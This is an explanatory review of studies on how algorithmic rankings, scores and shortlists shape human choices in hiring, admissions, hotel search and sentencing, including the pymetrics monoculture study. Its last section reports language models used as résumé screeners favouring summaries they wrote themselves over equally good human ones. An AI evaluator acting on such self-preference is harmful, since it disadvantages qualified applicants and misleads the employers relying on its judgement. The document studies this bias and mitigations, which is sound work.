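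A sophisticated reader can learn more than a naive one from the same display. But Guo and Spiess show that a policy designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and that finding the best such policy can be computationally intractable. They recommend designing for naive readers, which is simpler and still works well for both groups.

They tried this in a simulation with survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Showing at most ten facts, chosen separately for each home, cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. Extra facts can mislead a reader who combines them imperfectly, and the algorithm could hold those facts back. No people took part, so the simulation shows only that such an improvement is possible.

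Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader have the same aim. They note that a designer with a different aim could mislead the reader by choosing which true facts to show.

### When there is no agreed best option

All these results depend on a standard for a good choice. A photograph of a bear has a correct label, and the players in the wildfire game all wanted to save trees. But in hiring, two competent recruiters may prefer different candidates, and the data seldom show who was "qualified". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to use a substitute measure, and that a badly chosen one can perpetuate past bias.

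In the three-item example, a recruiter might rank B first because she values experience, while the algorithm ranks candidates by how long it predicts they will stay. Neither ranking need contain an error. The algorithm may still remove her first choice, but we can no longer call some of those removals corrections and others harm. The outcome has moved towards the aim of whoever chose what the algorithm predicts, as it did with the setter.

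This problem is explicit in group decisions, because there is no single right answer for voters with different preferences. Elkind and colleagues suggest judging a shortlist by what they call *recovery*, meaning that the final choice from the list should have the properties, such as fairness, that people would have wanted in a choice from the whole pool.

A list of popular options can fail this test. In their example, four voters are choosing two of five equally expensive projects to fund. Each voter has a different favourite, and all four have the fifth project as their second choice. A shortlist of the four favourites includes everyone's first choice, but whichever two projects win, the other two voters get neither their first nor their second choice. Those two voters are half the electorate, so half the money could fairly have gone to the fifth project, which they both prefer to either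 winner.

Elkind and colleagues offer recovery as a starting point for research and don't think it is sufficient. A shortlist might include the project that would have won a vote on the full pool but omit another that half the voters support. The result would be the same, but supporters of the missing project could reasonably feel manipulated and might not vote next time.

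## How far do people follow the order and advice they are shown?

An algorithm can affect a person's decision in two ways. It can change which cases she looks at, because people tend to start at the top of a list and stop before the end. It can also change how she judges a case, because she may be swayed by the score or recommendation shown beside it. This second effect is the anchoring in Donahue and colleagues' model, which could make a shortlist worse than the algorithm alone. The two effects need different remedies, because hiding the scores does not help an applicant whose file nobody opens, and a reader who opens every file may still simply copy the scores.

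### Position and attention

*Position bias* is the tendency to look at or choose an item because of its place in a list. It is hard to measure on an ordinary list because ranking algorithms put the most relevant items first. If the top hotel in a search gets the most clicks, the cause may be its position, or people may simply like that hotel more. Researchers can separate these explanations by putting the hotels in random order. The hotels in first place are then on average no better than those in 30th, so any consistent difference in clicks comes from position.

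*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses an experiment run by the travel website Expedia to study 166,036 hotel searches made between November 2012 and June 2013. About a third of the searches returned hotels in random order, and the rest returned them in Expedia's usual order. Ursu could see which hotels people clicked on for more details and which they booked.

In the random lists, people clicked on hotels in the first five places 6.2 percentage points more often than on otherwise similar hotels in 21st place or lower. This is a large difference, since people clicked on a listed hotel only about 4% of the time. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

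Hotels near the top of the list sold more because more people opened their pages. Once someone had opened a hotel's page, its place in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 6.7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking. The estimated difference in this rate between the first five places and those from 21st down was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way.

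In Expedia's usual order, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. The algorithm had put better-matched hotels first, but someone with only those data might have concluded that position changes what people think of a hotel. Ursu also reviews earlier search-engine studies, including one of Google and Bing that found the same kind of overestimate of position's effect, and one of an experiment that moved the best-matching result to third place.

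People might click near the top because they expect the best hotels there, or because looking further takes effort. Ursu separated these explanations using advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia often placed in positions 5, 11, 17 and 23. An advertisement in position 5 moves the fifth hotel down to position 6, but it is still the fifth hotel listed, so people have no new reason to think it worse. They clicked on it less anyway, and Ursu concluded that effort was the cause. Her thesis estimated the average position effect, expressed as a cost to the customer, at $2.64, and the journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) lowered it to $1.92. Some earlier estimates, made without random ordering, were as high as $35.

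The finding about bookings is less certain than the finding about clicks. Expedia's data left out searches without a click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. People who click on the 30th hotel have also scrolled further than most and may be keener to book, which could hide a small effect of position on their judgement. Hotel customers are spending their own money, so they have a good reason to read the details, and recruiters on a live hiring platform may behave differently.

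### Recommendations beside a résumé

A person who opens every file can still be affected by the second route. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked US participants from an online panel to choose three of five candidates for a job interview. Everyone could read all five résumés, so participants had the same options with and without AI advice.

Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men. Their names and their memberships in student and cultural associations indicated their race. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. So in the remaining scenarios, participants always filled the three places with two candidates from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the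 two were White.

The experiment covered 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. The analysis used 1,526 scenarios from 528 participants. Each participant first chose without AI and then went through three scenarios with simulated recommendations, in random order:

- *Neutral* advice recommended one candidate from each group.
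- *Moderately biased* advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models did in a simulated screening, or favoured the other group equally often.
- *Severely biased* advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the AI favoured White candidates and the estimated share in which participants did.

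| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
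| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices closely matched the bias in the moderately biased advice and showed most of the bias in the severely biased advice. The differences between severely biased and neutral advice were all statistically significant, as were two of the four between moderately biased and neutral advice.

The 90% figure is how often White candidates got two of the places, not the share of places that went to them. Without any bias, each of the four qualified candidates has a 75% chance of selection. Under severe bias in favour of White candidates for high-status jobs, the chance is about 95% for a White candidate and 55% for an equally qualified candidate from the other group, which is still a big difference.

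The equal qualifications also made the advice easy to follow. Participants with no strong reason to prefer anyone lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have passed over a clearly stronger candidate on its advice. Participants also picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios, although the AI never recommended him, so some may have been reading carelessly.

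Participants who called the recommendations unimportant could still be influenced by them. Severe bias in the recommendations changed these participants' choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily. The analysis was exploratory, so this result needs a separate test.

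Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening task, and others took it afterwards. Such tests, which many employers use in bias training, measure how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Participants who took the test first showed a 13% higher preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs and a similarly lower preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The test seems to have affected how participants matched race to jobs in general. Wilson and colleagues found no significant sign that it reduced the influence of the AI's recommendations, so the study is weak evidence that bias training protects against biased advice.

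### Scores in college admissions

A much larger experiment with real decisions found hardly any effect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. They could use the score to decide which applications to read earlier or more closely, but no one was admitted or rejected automatically because of it.

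Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether the same applicant would fare better with a higher score. They define *algorithmic sensitivity* as

$$AS = E\left[Y(a^H) - Y(a^L)\right]$$

where $Y(a^H)$ is 1 if the officers would admit the applicant after seeing the more favourable score and 0 if they would not, $Y(a^L)$ is the same for the less favourable score, and $E$ denotes the average over applicants. If officers would admit 40% with the higher score and 30% with the lower, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The definition does not require anyone to know which applicants deserved a place, so it also suits decisions with no agreed right answer.

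Lee and colleagues built two models of similar accuracy, because deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical. One model was trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. They scored 14,305 applicants (73.2%) differently, by about two points on average. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

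Among those 14,305 applicants, seeing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.21$). Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. For example, among applicants whose score from the first model was three points higher, the admission rate was lower when officers saw the higher score.

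The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only 5.44% of applicants overall and about 4% of those on whom the models disagreed, so one extra point would raise the latter group's chance of admission by a quarter. The best estimate, a rise from about 4.0% to 4.4%, would also matter to an applicant if it were real. Lee and colleagues have good evidence that officers did not simply copy the score, but it could still have had a modest influence.

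The officers admitted applicants with high scores more often. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores were a meaningful input, but the models learned from past admissions decisions, so they would tend to favour the same people as the officers even if the officers never looked at the scores. Expedia's usual ranking has the same problem. All the officers had scores, so the experiment can't measure the scores' total effect. Lee and colleagues consider two explanations for the small effect they found. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it but ignored small differences. The experiment's design can't distinguish between these.

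### Why the two experiments might differ

Expertise is one possible reason for the difference, since Wilson and colleagues studied members of an online panel, while Lee and colleagues studied professionals whose job is to judge applicants. But in an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found that participants with hiring experience followed the AI about as much as the others did, though few panel members are likely to have screened applicants for a living.

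The stakes differed too, since the panel members' choices affected nobody. But high stakes do not guarantee that people will decide independently. Lee and colleagues describe research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. The judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. In a randomised experiment with a different risk assessment, used before trial, giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

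Time may also have mattered. The panel members had four minutes to review five résumés before they disappeared. Wilson and colleagues chose the limit to resemble real screening, where people under pressure may rely on shortcuts. Admissions officers also faced growing numbers of applications, but they read essays and recommendation letters. The models' data did not include the letters, so the officers had information that the score did not reflect.

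The difference in the form of the advice may matter more. The panel members saw which candidates the AI recommended, and they had to pick someone. The admissions officers saw a score that the university presented as a rough guide to where to spend their attention. The change in advice was also much smaller in the admissions experiment, where the typical applicant's score moved by a couple of points, whereas in Wilson and colleagues' severe conditions the AI's recommendations switched from one group to the other.

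Finally, most applicants to a university that admits one in 18 are likely to be rejected whatever their score, so even a persuasive score could change few decisions. The panel members, by contrast, were always choosing among nearly equal options. Advice plausibly has the most influence when the cases are close, the advice clearly favors one option, and the person has little other information. But this is a guess, because neither study varied these conditions one at a time.

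### When departing from a recommendation is costly

People may also follow advice they doubt, because a mistake would get them into more trouble if they had gone against the advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it.

In one of their examples, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble has a cost of $c_I$. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear has a cost of $c_{II}$. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost low releases the defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

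$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

Suppose that the algorithm recommends jail, and that the judge bears an extra personal cost, $\Delta$, if she releases the defendant and it goes wrong. Her limit falls to

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

If all three costs equal 1, the risk above which the judge jails a defendant falls from 50% to 33%. Suppose she has questioned the defendant, considered the algorithm's advice, and puts the risk at 40%. She would release him if she cared only about the outcome, but she jails him because she fears blame.

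The model separates two reasons for following advice. The recommendation may contain information about the defendant, and if it does, the judge is right to revise her estimate of the risk. She may also change how much risk she will accept because contradicting the recommendation carries an extra penalty, even though that penalty gives her no information about the defendant. Frequent agreement with an algorithm therefore doesn't show by itself whether people learned from it or were afraid to contradict it.

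McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people never follow recommendations less when they face more blame for going against one and being wrong, and that the added blame never improves decisions from the system designer's point of view. The harm arises when a judge follows the recommendation instead of acting on what she learned in court. In some settings, any recommendation would then be worse than none. The problem tends to be greater when the outcome is hard to predict, because a judge who is certain that a release will go well has no blame to fear.

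Institutions can be part of the reason a mistake is worse for people who went against the advice. A doctor who departs from accepted practice may face a malpractice suit if the patient comes to harm, and a manager finds it easier to explain a bad hire if the algorithm recommended the candidate. The reason can also be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and may count a mistake as a loss if following the advice would have avoided it.

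People are often blamed more for one kind of mistake than the other because of selective labels, which means that the outcome is seen only for some decisions. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or a manager rejects a good applicant, nobody sees the mistake. Fear of blame therefore tends to push people to follow the algorithm when it recommends jail or rejection, and much less when it recommends release or hiring.

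The model fits the admissions experiment reasonably well, since the university presented its score as a guide to where officers should focus rather than as a recommendation, and officers had less reason to fear contradicting it. It explains less about the panel members, who faced no audit and had little to lose by disagreeing with the AI. They may have assumed its advice reflected information they lacked, or just wanted to finish.

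### Withholding some recommendations

A designer can give a recommendation less often if it distorts decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess also propose giving a neutral "don't know" answer, or hiding the risk score, when the algorithm is least sure what to do. Although withholding this information could only hurt a judge who didn't fear blame, a borderline score may do more harm than good when the judge does.

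In another of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each have one piece of evidence, a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The probability of a bad outcome is the average of the two numbers. Both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, and the judge bears an extra loss of 1 if she releases someone whose score is above 50% and the outcome is bad.

Suppose the algorithm's number is 0.55, which gives a risk score of 52.5%.

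| Situation | The judge releases if her own number is at most |
|---|---|
| She sees the score and fears no blame | 0.45 |
| She sees the score and fears blame | 0.12 |
| The algorithm withholds the score | 0.50 |

The first row shows the best possible rule. When a judge who fears blame sees the score, she jails everyone whose number on her side is between 0.12 and 0.45, which is a third of the defendants with this score. Without the score, she releases those between 0.45 and 0.50, who should be jailed by the same standard. They are only 5% of the defendants, and all are close calls.

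Withholding the score works less well the further the score is from 50%, because the judge loses more useful information. In this example, the best range to withhold, if centred on 50%, is about 40% to 60%, which covers around four cases in ten.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some policy with a neutral answer always does at least as well as the better of the person and the algorithm deciding alone, provided that the neutral answer has no drawbacks of its own. That condition may not hold in practice. A judge might read a missing score as a warning, or her supervisors might see it as a reason for caution. Borderline cases also take more work without advice, and an office that bought the software to save time may not have the staff to do it. DWP goes further with its advances model and hides the risk rating from the employee in every case.

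A later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), tested different kinds of advice in an online game. Each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. The most successful design assumed that people would follow advice only when they were unsure, and was built to help in those cases. Participants who used it did better than unaided participants and better than the best algorithm alone. This result is uncommon. The paper cites a review of 53 articles that compared a person, an algorithm and the two together, and the combination did best in only 16.

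The game supports the general idea of designing advice around how people react to it, but it does not directly test withholding borderline scores. It concentrated on cases where the person was unsure, while the earlier model withholds scores where the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, and these will often be different cases.

### Time per case

However the system is designed, reviewers need time to use their independent knowledge. The time they spend on each case is therefore a useful sign of how much they could have contributed.

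An extreme example comes from press reports about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to identify people as targets in Gaza. Two sister publications, +972 and Local Call, reported the story (Fortune, 2024). Abraham (2024) wrote in +972 that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. The reports relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. Four of them said the system had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to an account carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

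A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports +972's claims that human reviews were often "a rubber stamp" lasting as little as 20 seconds, and that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. It also reports that the army denies this and says the data are only advisory and people still make the key decisions.

Both accounts could be accurate about who formally approved a strike, but they disagree about whether the approval involved any real judgement. The claim that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each name bears directly on that. At that rate, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. According to the column, the errors included people who shared a name with a Hamas member or had inherited someone's phone. A reviewer would normally have to consult other records to discover this. If she has only 20 seconds, she will probably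 approve most of the mistakes along with the correct identifications, leaving the error rate almost unchanged. However, the claim about time comes from unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check it without the army's records.

The length of a review doesn't by itself show how thorough or independent it was. A DWP case manager can tell within seconds that a message about a changed phone number is not an emergency, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé and still followed the AI closely. It is more useful to compare the time a reviewer has with the time a competent person would need to check the same case without the algorithm. If that check takes an hour and the reviewer has 20 seconds, she can confirm little more than that the record is complete.

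Organisations can easily log time per case, and a short time is harder to explain away than a low override rate, which may simply mean that the algorithm is good. Tracking time also shows when reviews are becoming less thorough. If the invented benefits agency lowered its cut-off to flag 800 claims instead of 400 without hiring anyone, caseworkers would have half as much time for each claim. They would still decide every flagged claim, but they would be less likely to find anything the algorithm had missed.

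## What do algorithmic shortlists change in hiring?

Recruiters often have far more candidates than they can review, so an algorithm's score may rule some out for an interview before anyone reads their CVs. How often this happens depends on how often recruiters look beyond the shortlist. For a job seeker, it also matters how many other employers use the same software.

### From CV to interview

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how recruiters find candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Job seekers add their CVs to a database, and recruiters contact them about vacancies. On many other platforms, people apply for a particular job, but the steps are similar.

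1. *Parsing.* Software turns the CV into text and data that a computer can search. At Jobindex, it also assigns the CV to at least one of 87 job categories.
2. *Matching score.* A model processes the text of a job advertisement together with the text of a CV and predicts how well they match.
3. *Ranked list.* The recruiter gets the 100 CVs with the highest scores.
4. *Recruiter's view.* She sees each person's work history, education and skills, but no name, photo, date of birth or gender. She can go through the list, skip it, or search the whole database of over 180,000 CVs with keywords and filters.
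5. *Contact.* She writes to about 23 people per job on average.
6. *Interview.* The employer decides whom to interview and hire. Jobindex does not learn the result.

At step 4, the recruiter can still reach someone the algorithm ranked low by searching the whole database. Someone who appears neither on the list nor in the search results will not hear about the job from the recruiter.

Other systems leave less room for this. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Its models scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Employers could still consider these applicants, but positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so the paper treats a missing recommendation as a rejection. It cites a study of smaller applicant pools in which people ranked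 in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time.

### Recruiters with and without the list

Jobindex introduced its list of recommended candidates in 2023. Kaya and Bogers analysed 27 months of logs ending in July 2025. Recruiters completed 66,654 jobs in that time. The analysis covers 58,765 of them and leaves out the rest, mainly because several recruiters worked on the same job. Recruiters checked the list in 37,070 of these 58,765 jobs and skipped it in the other 21,695.

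To measure gender balance, Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate of women in the database by that of men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio of 0.8 means a woman was four-fifths as likely as a man to be selected. To measure the algorithm alone, they assumed that a recruiter contacted the usual number of people for each job, in order from the top of the list.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
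|---|---|
| Top of the algorithm's list, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| Part of the 0.854 group found on the list | 0.791 |
| Part of the 0.854 group found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The Jobindex recruiters who checked the list made their own choices from it. Even the candidates they contacted from the list were more evenly balanced between men and women than those at the top of it. The recruiters could not see candidates' gender, so they may simply have valued qualities that the algorithm underrated and that were more common among women. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues' participants mostly reproduced the bias in the advice they saw.

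Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce fairer results than either alone. But the comparison was not randomised, because recruiters chose when to use the algorithm's list, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed.

The algorithm's lists suggest that it mattered which jobs recruiters chose to check. The software made a list for every job, even when recruiters did not look at it. The ratio at the top of the list was 0.710 for jobs where they looked and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where they did not. Looking at the list cannot have caused that difference of about 0.03, so the two groups of jobs probably differed to begin with. The mix of jobs could therefore account for most of the supposed benefit of combining recruiters and algorithm, which is only 0.041 (the paper's text gives 0.063, which does not match its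 table).

The ratio also compares all women in the database with all men, regardless of their qualifications. Men have 81% of the CVs in the electrician category, so a vacancy for an electrician will lower the ratio even if the recruiter treats every electrician equally. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing men and women within each job category. Recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate than women in about 85% of the categories. In childcare, where women have 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73.

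Recruiters who skipped the list also relied on an algorithm, because they found people with a search engine, which returns some CVs and not others. The study compares two ways of forming a set of options, and no one reads all 180,000 CVs in either.

### Balancing the list

If a shortlist has few women, a designer can add more. Whether this changes who gets the job depends on the person choosing. Suppose a list has ten equally qualified candidates, and a recruiter who prefers men is twice as likely to pick any given man as any given woman. With three women on the list, the chance that the recruiter picks a woman is 3/(3 + 14), or 18%. With five, it rises to 5/(5 + 10), or 33%. Balancing the list nearly doubles the chance but leaves it below 50%, and it would have no effect if the recruiter only picked men.

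An experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019) found a similar limit. Kaya and Bogers report that giving people gender-balanced lists of candidates to assess reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

The Rooney Rule requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites work by Farajollahzadeh and colleagues on how this kind of balancing can backfire when interview places are scarce and the information available beforehand is unreliable.

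### Adding an AI interview

A shortlist can also change because recruiters learn something new about candidates. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two randomised experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1. The platform's AI system interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and rates their skills in a report for the recruiter.

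In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who did not. In the second, they randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering job to a process with or without the AI interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group each came from.

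| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted candidates | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the final interview, without AI report | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Passed the final interview, with AI report | 46% | 54.3% |
| Difference in percentage points | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Standard error | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| *p*-value | 0.034 | 0.149 |

The hiring managers made every final decision under the same conditions, but the results differed because recruiters sent them different candidates. In the first experiment, recruiters with the report picked candidates whose CVs scored lower on the platform's keyword match but who had shown stronger skills in the AI interview. Candidates with strong skill ratings did about equally well with the hiring manager whether or not the recruiter had the report, but more of them reached that stage when the recruiter had it.

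The numbers are small, however. In the second experiment, 19 of 35 candidates passed with the AI interview and 12 of 35 without it. This difference of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but adjusting for candidates' characteristics raises it to 26 points and makes it statistically significant. The process with the AI interview also had almost three times as many applicants to choose from, and a simulation suggests that the larger pool alone could account for 4.5 points.

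In each comparison, both recruiters saw an automated score for the CV, so the experiments show the value of extra information rather than of replacing human judgement with AI. They cover only technical jobs, mostly junior ones. Passing an interview does not show that someone will do the job well, and nobody measured how the candidates performed once hired.

In the second experiment, the AI interview also became a filter. Only a quarter of the 25,536 people invited to it completed it. The selection was formally soft, because the recruiter also received the other 19,133 applications and could have shortlisted any of them. In practice, the recruiter considered only people who had completed the interview, so it had the effect of hard selection.

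The applicants who dropped out had CVs only slightly weaker than the others'. Applicants' predicted chance of passing the AI interview did not explain who left, once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as experience and education. Those who finished the interview were more likely to report a new job five months later, even if they had failed it. Aka and colleagues think these applicants may have been searching harder. The filter may therefore have favoured motivated people, but it would also exclude a good engineer who had no time for an unpaid interview with a machine. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on AI interviews for each hour that recruiters saved.

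### One company screening for many employers

For a study of pymetrics that Stanford University publicised in May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played the games from how random people in its database did. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position.

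US regulators use a guideline called the *four-fifths rule* to look for possible discrimination. A hiring process needs scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The first figure is 90% of the second, so the company met the guideline overall.

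Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of individual positions fell short of this standard for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants, counting only positions with enough data. An overall average can hide this, because a group that does badly in one job may do well in another. Some of these positions were popular, so they received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the university's summary of the study, gives these figures as shares of applicants, but the paper gives them as shares of applications. The paper 's figures for applicants are higher, with 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applying to at least one such position.

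If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. The employers did not necessarily break the law, which may allow a difference that serves a genuine business need. The study doesn't show whom the same employers would have picked without the software, so it can't establish Stanford HAI's claim that such tools "increase racial bias". About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the study may have missed some affected positions.

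### Rejection everywhere

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so an applicant whom the algorithm underrates may lose several chances at once. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some applicants would be rejected everywhere even if every employer decided independently. With a 41.8% chance of rejection for each position, the average at pymetrics, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this more carefully, using the actual rejection rate for each position, and found that complete rejection was still more common than expected for every number of applications.

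This has direct causes at pymetrics. Employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant got exactly the same score from every employer using the same model. More often, the models differed but used the same gameplay. An applicant's results counted towards every application in the next 330 days, so poor results from one session could hurt their chances for most of a year.

But separate employers would also tend to reject the same people if some applicants were weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment looked independent, but the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, so differences in quality could cause little repeated rejection. The comparison therefore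 can't separate the effect of shared software from that of real differences between applicants.

A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants had a chance elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 of its models, and at least 52 of the models recommended each person. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers simulated each person applying to a plausible range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation would still only get the applicant considered by a recruiter.

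### Can a better algorithm lead to worse hiring?

Employers can also lose from a monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when two firms share one algorithm, the average quality of the people they hire can fall, even if the algorithm judges each case more accurately than the firms do.

An invented example shows how. Two employers each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either employer. A coin toss decides who chooses first. Each employer can rank the candidates itself or buy an algorithm that gives every buyer the same ranking. Errors follow the Mallows model from the earlier example with three items, with $q = 0.5$ for the employers' own independent rankings and $q = 0.46$ for the algorithm. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for an employer's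 own ranking.

| What the employers use | Average value of a hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 1.241 each |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 each |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 1.277 for that one, 1.229 for the other |

Each employer gains by buying the algorithm, whether or not the other buys it. But if both buy it, both do slightly worse than if neither had. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both employers miss her, whereas an employer with its own ranking might still notice her. The chance that one of them hires the best candidate is 88.4% if neither buys the algorithm and 87.3% if both do.

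The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and recent papers argue that such losses are often modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the harm is limited if firms can choose rationally whether to share an algorithm. It adds that one shared algorithm could do at least as well as many separate ones by combining the information they would have used.

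Employers can also use the same scores differently. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), if all firms interview the top scorers, each candidate gets the same answer from every firm. Welfare can improve a great deal if firms consider which candidates their competitors are likely to pursue. An employer might then interview someone further down the list because the top candidates will have other offers.

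These results mostly concern the total benefit to everyone in the market. Even if the average loss is small, an applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates may bear a large part of it. In the pymetrics data, rejections cluster on the same people, but the data do not show whether employers hired worse staff as a result.

### Applications that language models prefer

Many applicants now use large language models to help write their applications, and some employers use such models to screen them. An applicant's choice of writing tool can then affect who makes the shortlist.

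Xu and colleagues took 2,245 real résumés written before language models were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the text, the main models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to pick their own summary than the human one. At 82 points, a model picked its own about 91% of the time.

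Models favoured their own summaries less consistently when the alternative came from another model rather than a person. DeepSeek-V3 still preferred its own, but GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no consistent pattern. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The evaluating models saw only the two summaries they were comparing, so the effect may be smaller when they also see applicants' education and experience. Telling a model to ignore who wrote a text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own work over human writing by 17 to 63%.

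*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models, independent of candidate quality* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters. The scoring models broadly agreed on which models' letters they favored. The largest average advantage for any model's letters was 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when the scoring model was given only the letter, and 0.12 points when it was also given the CV.

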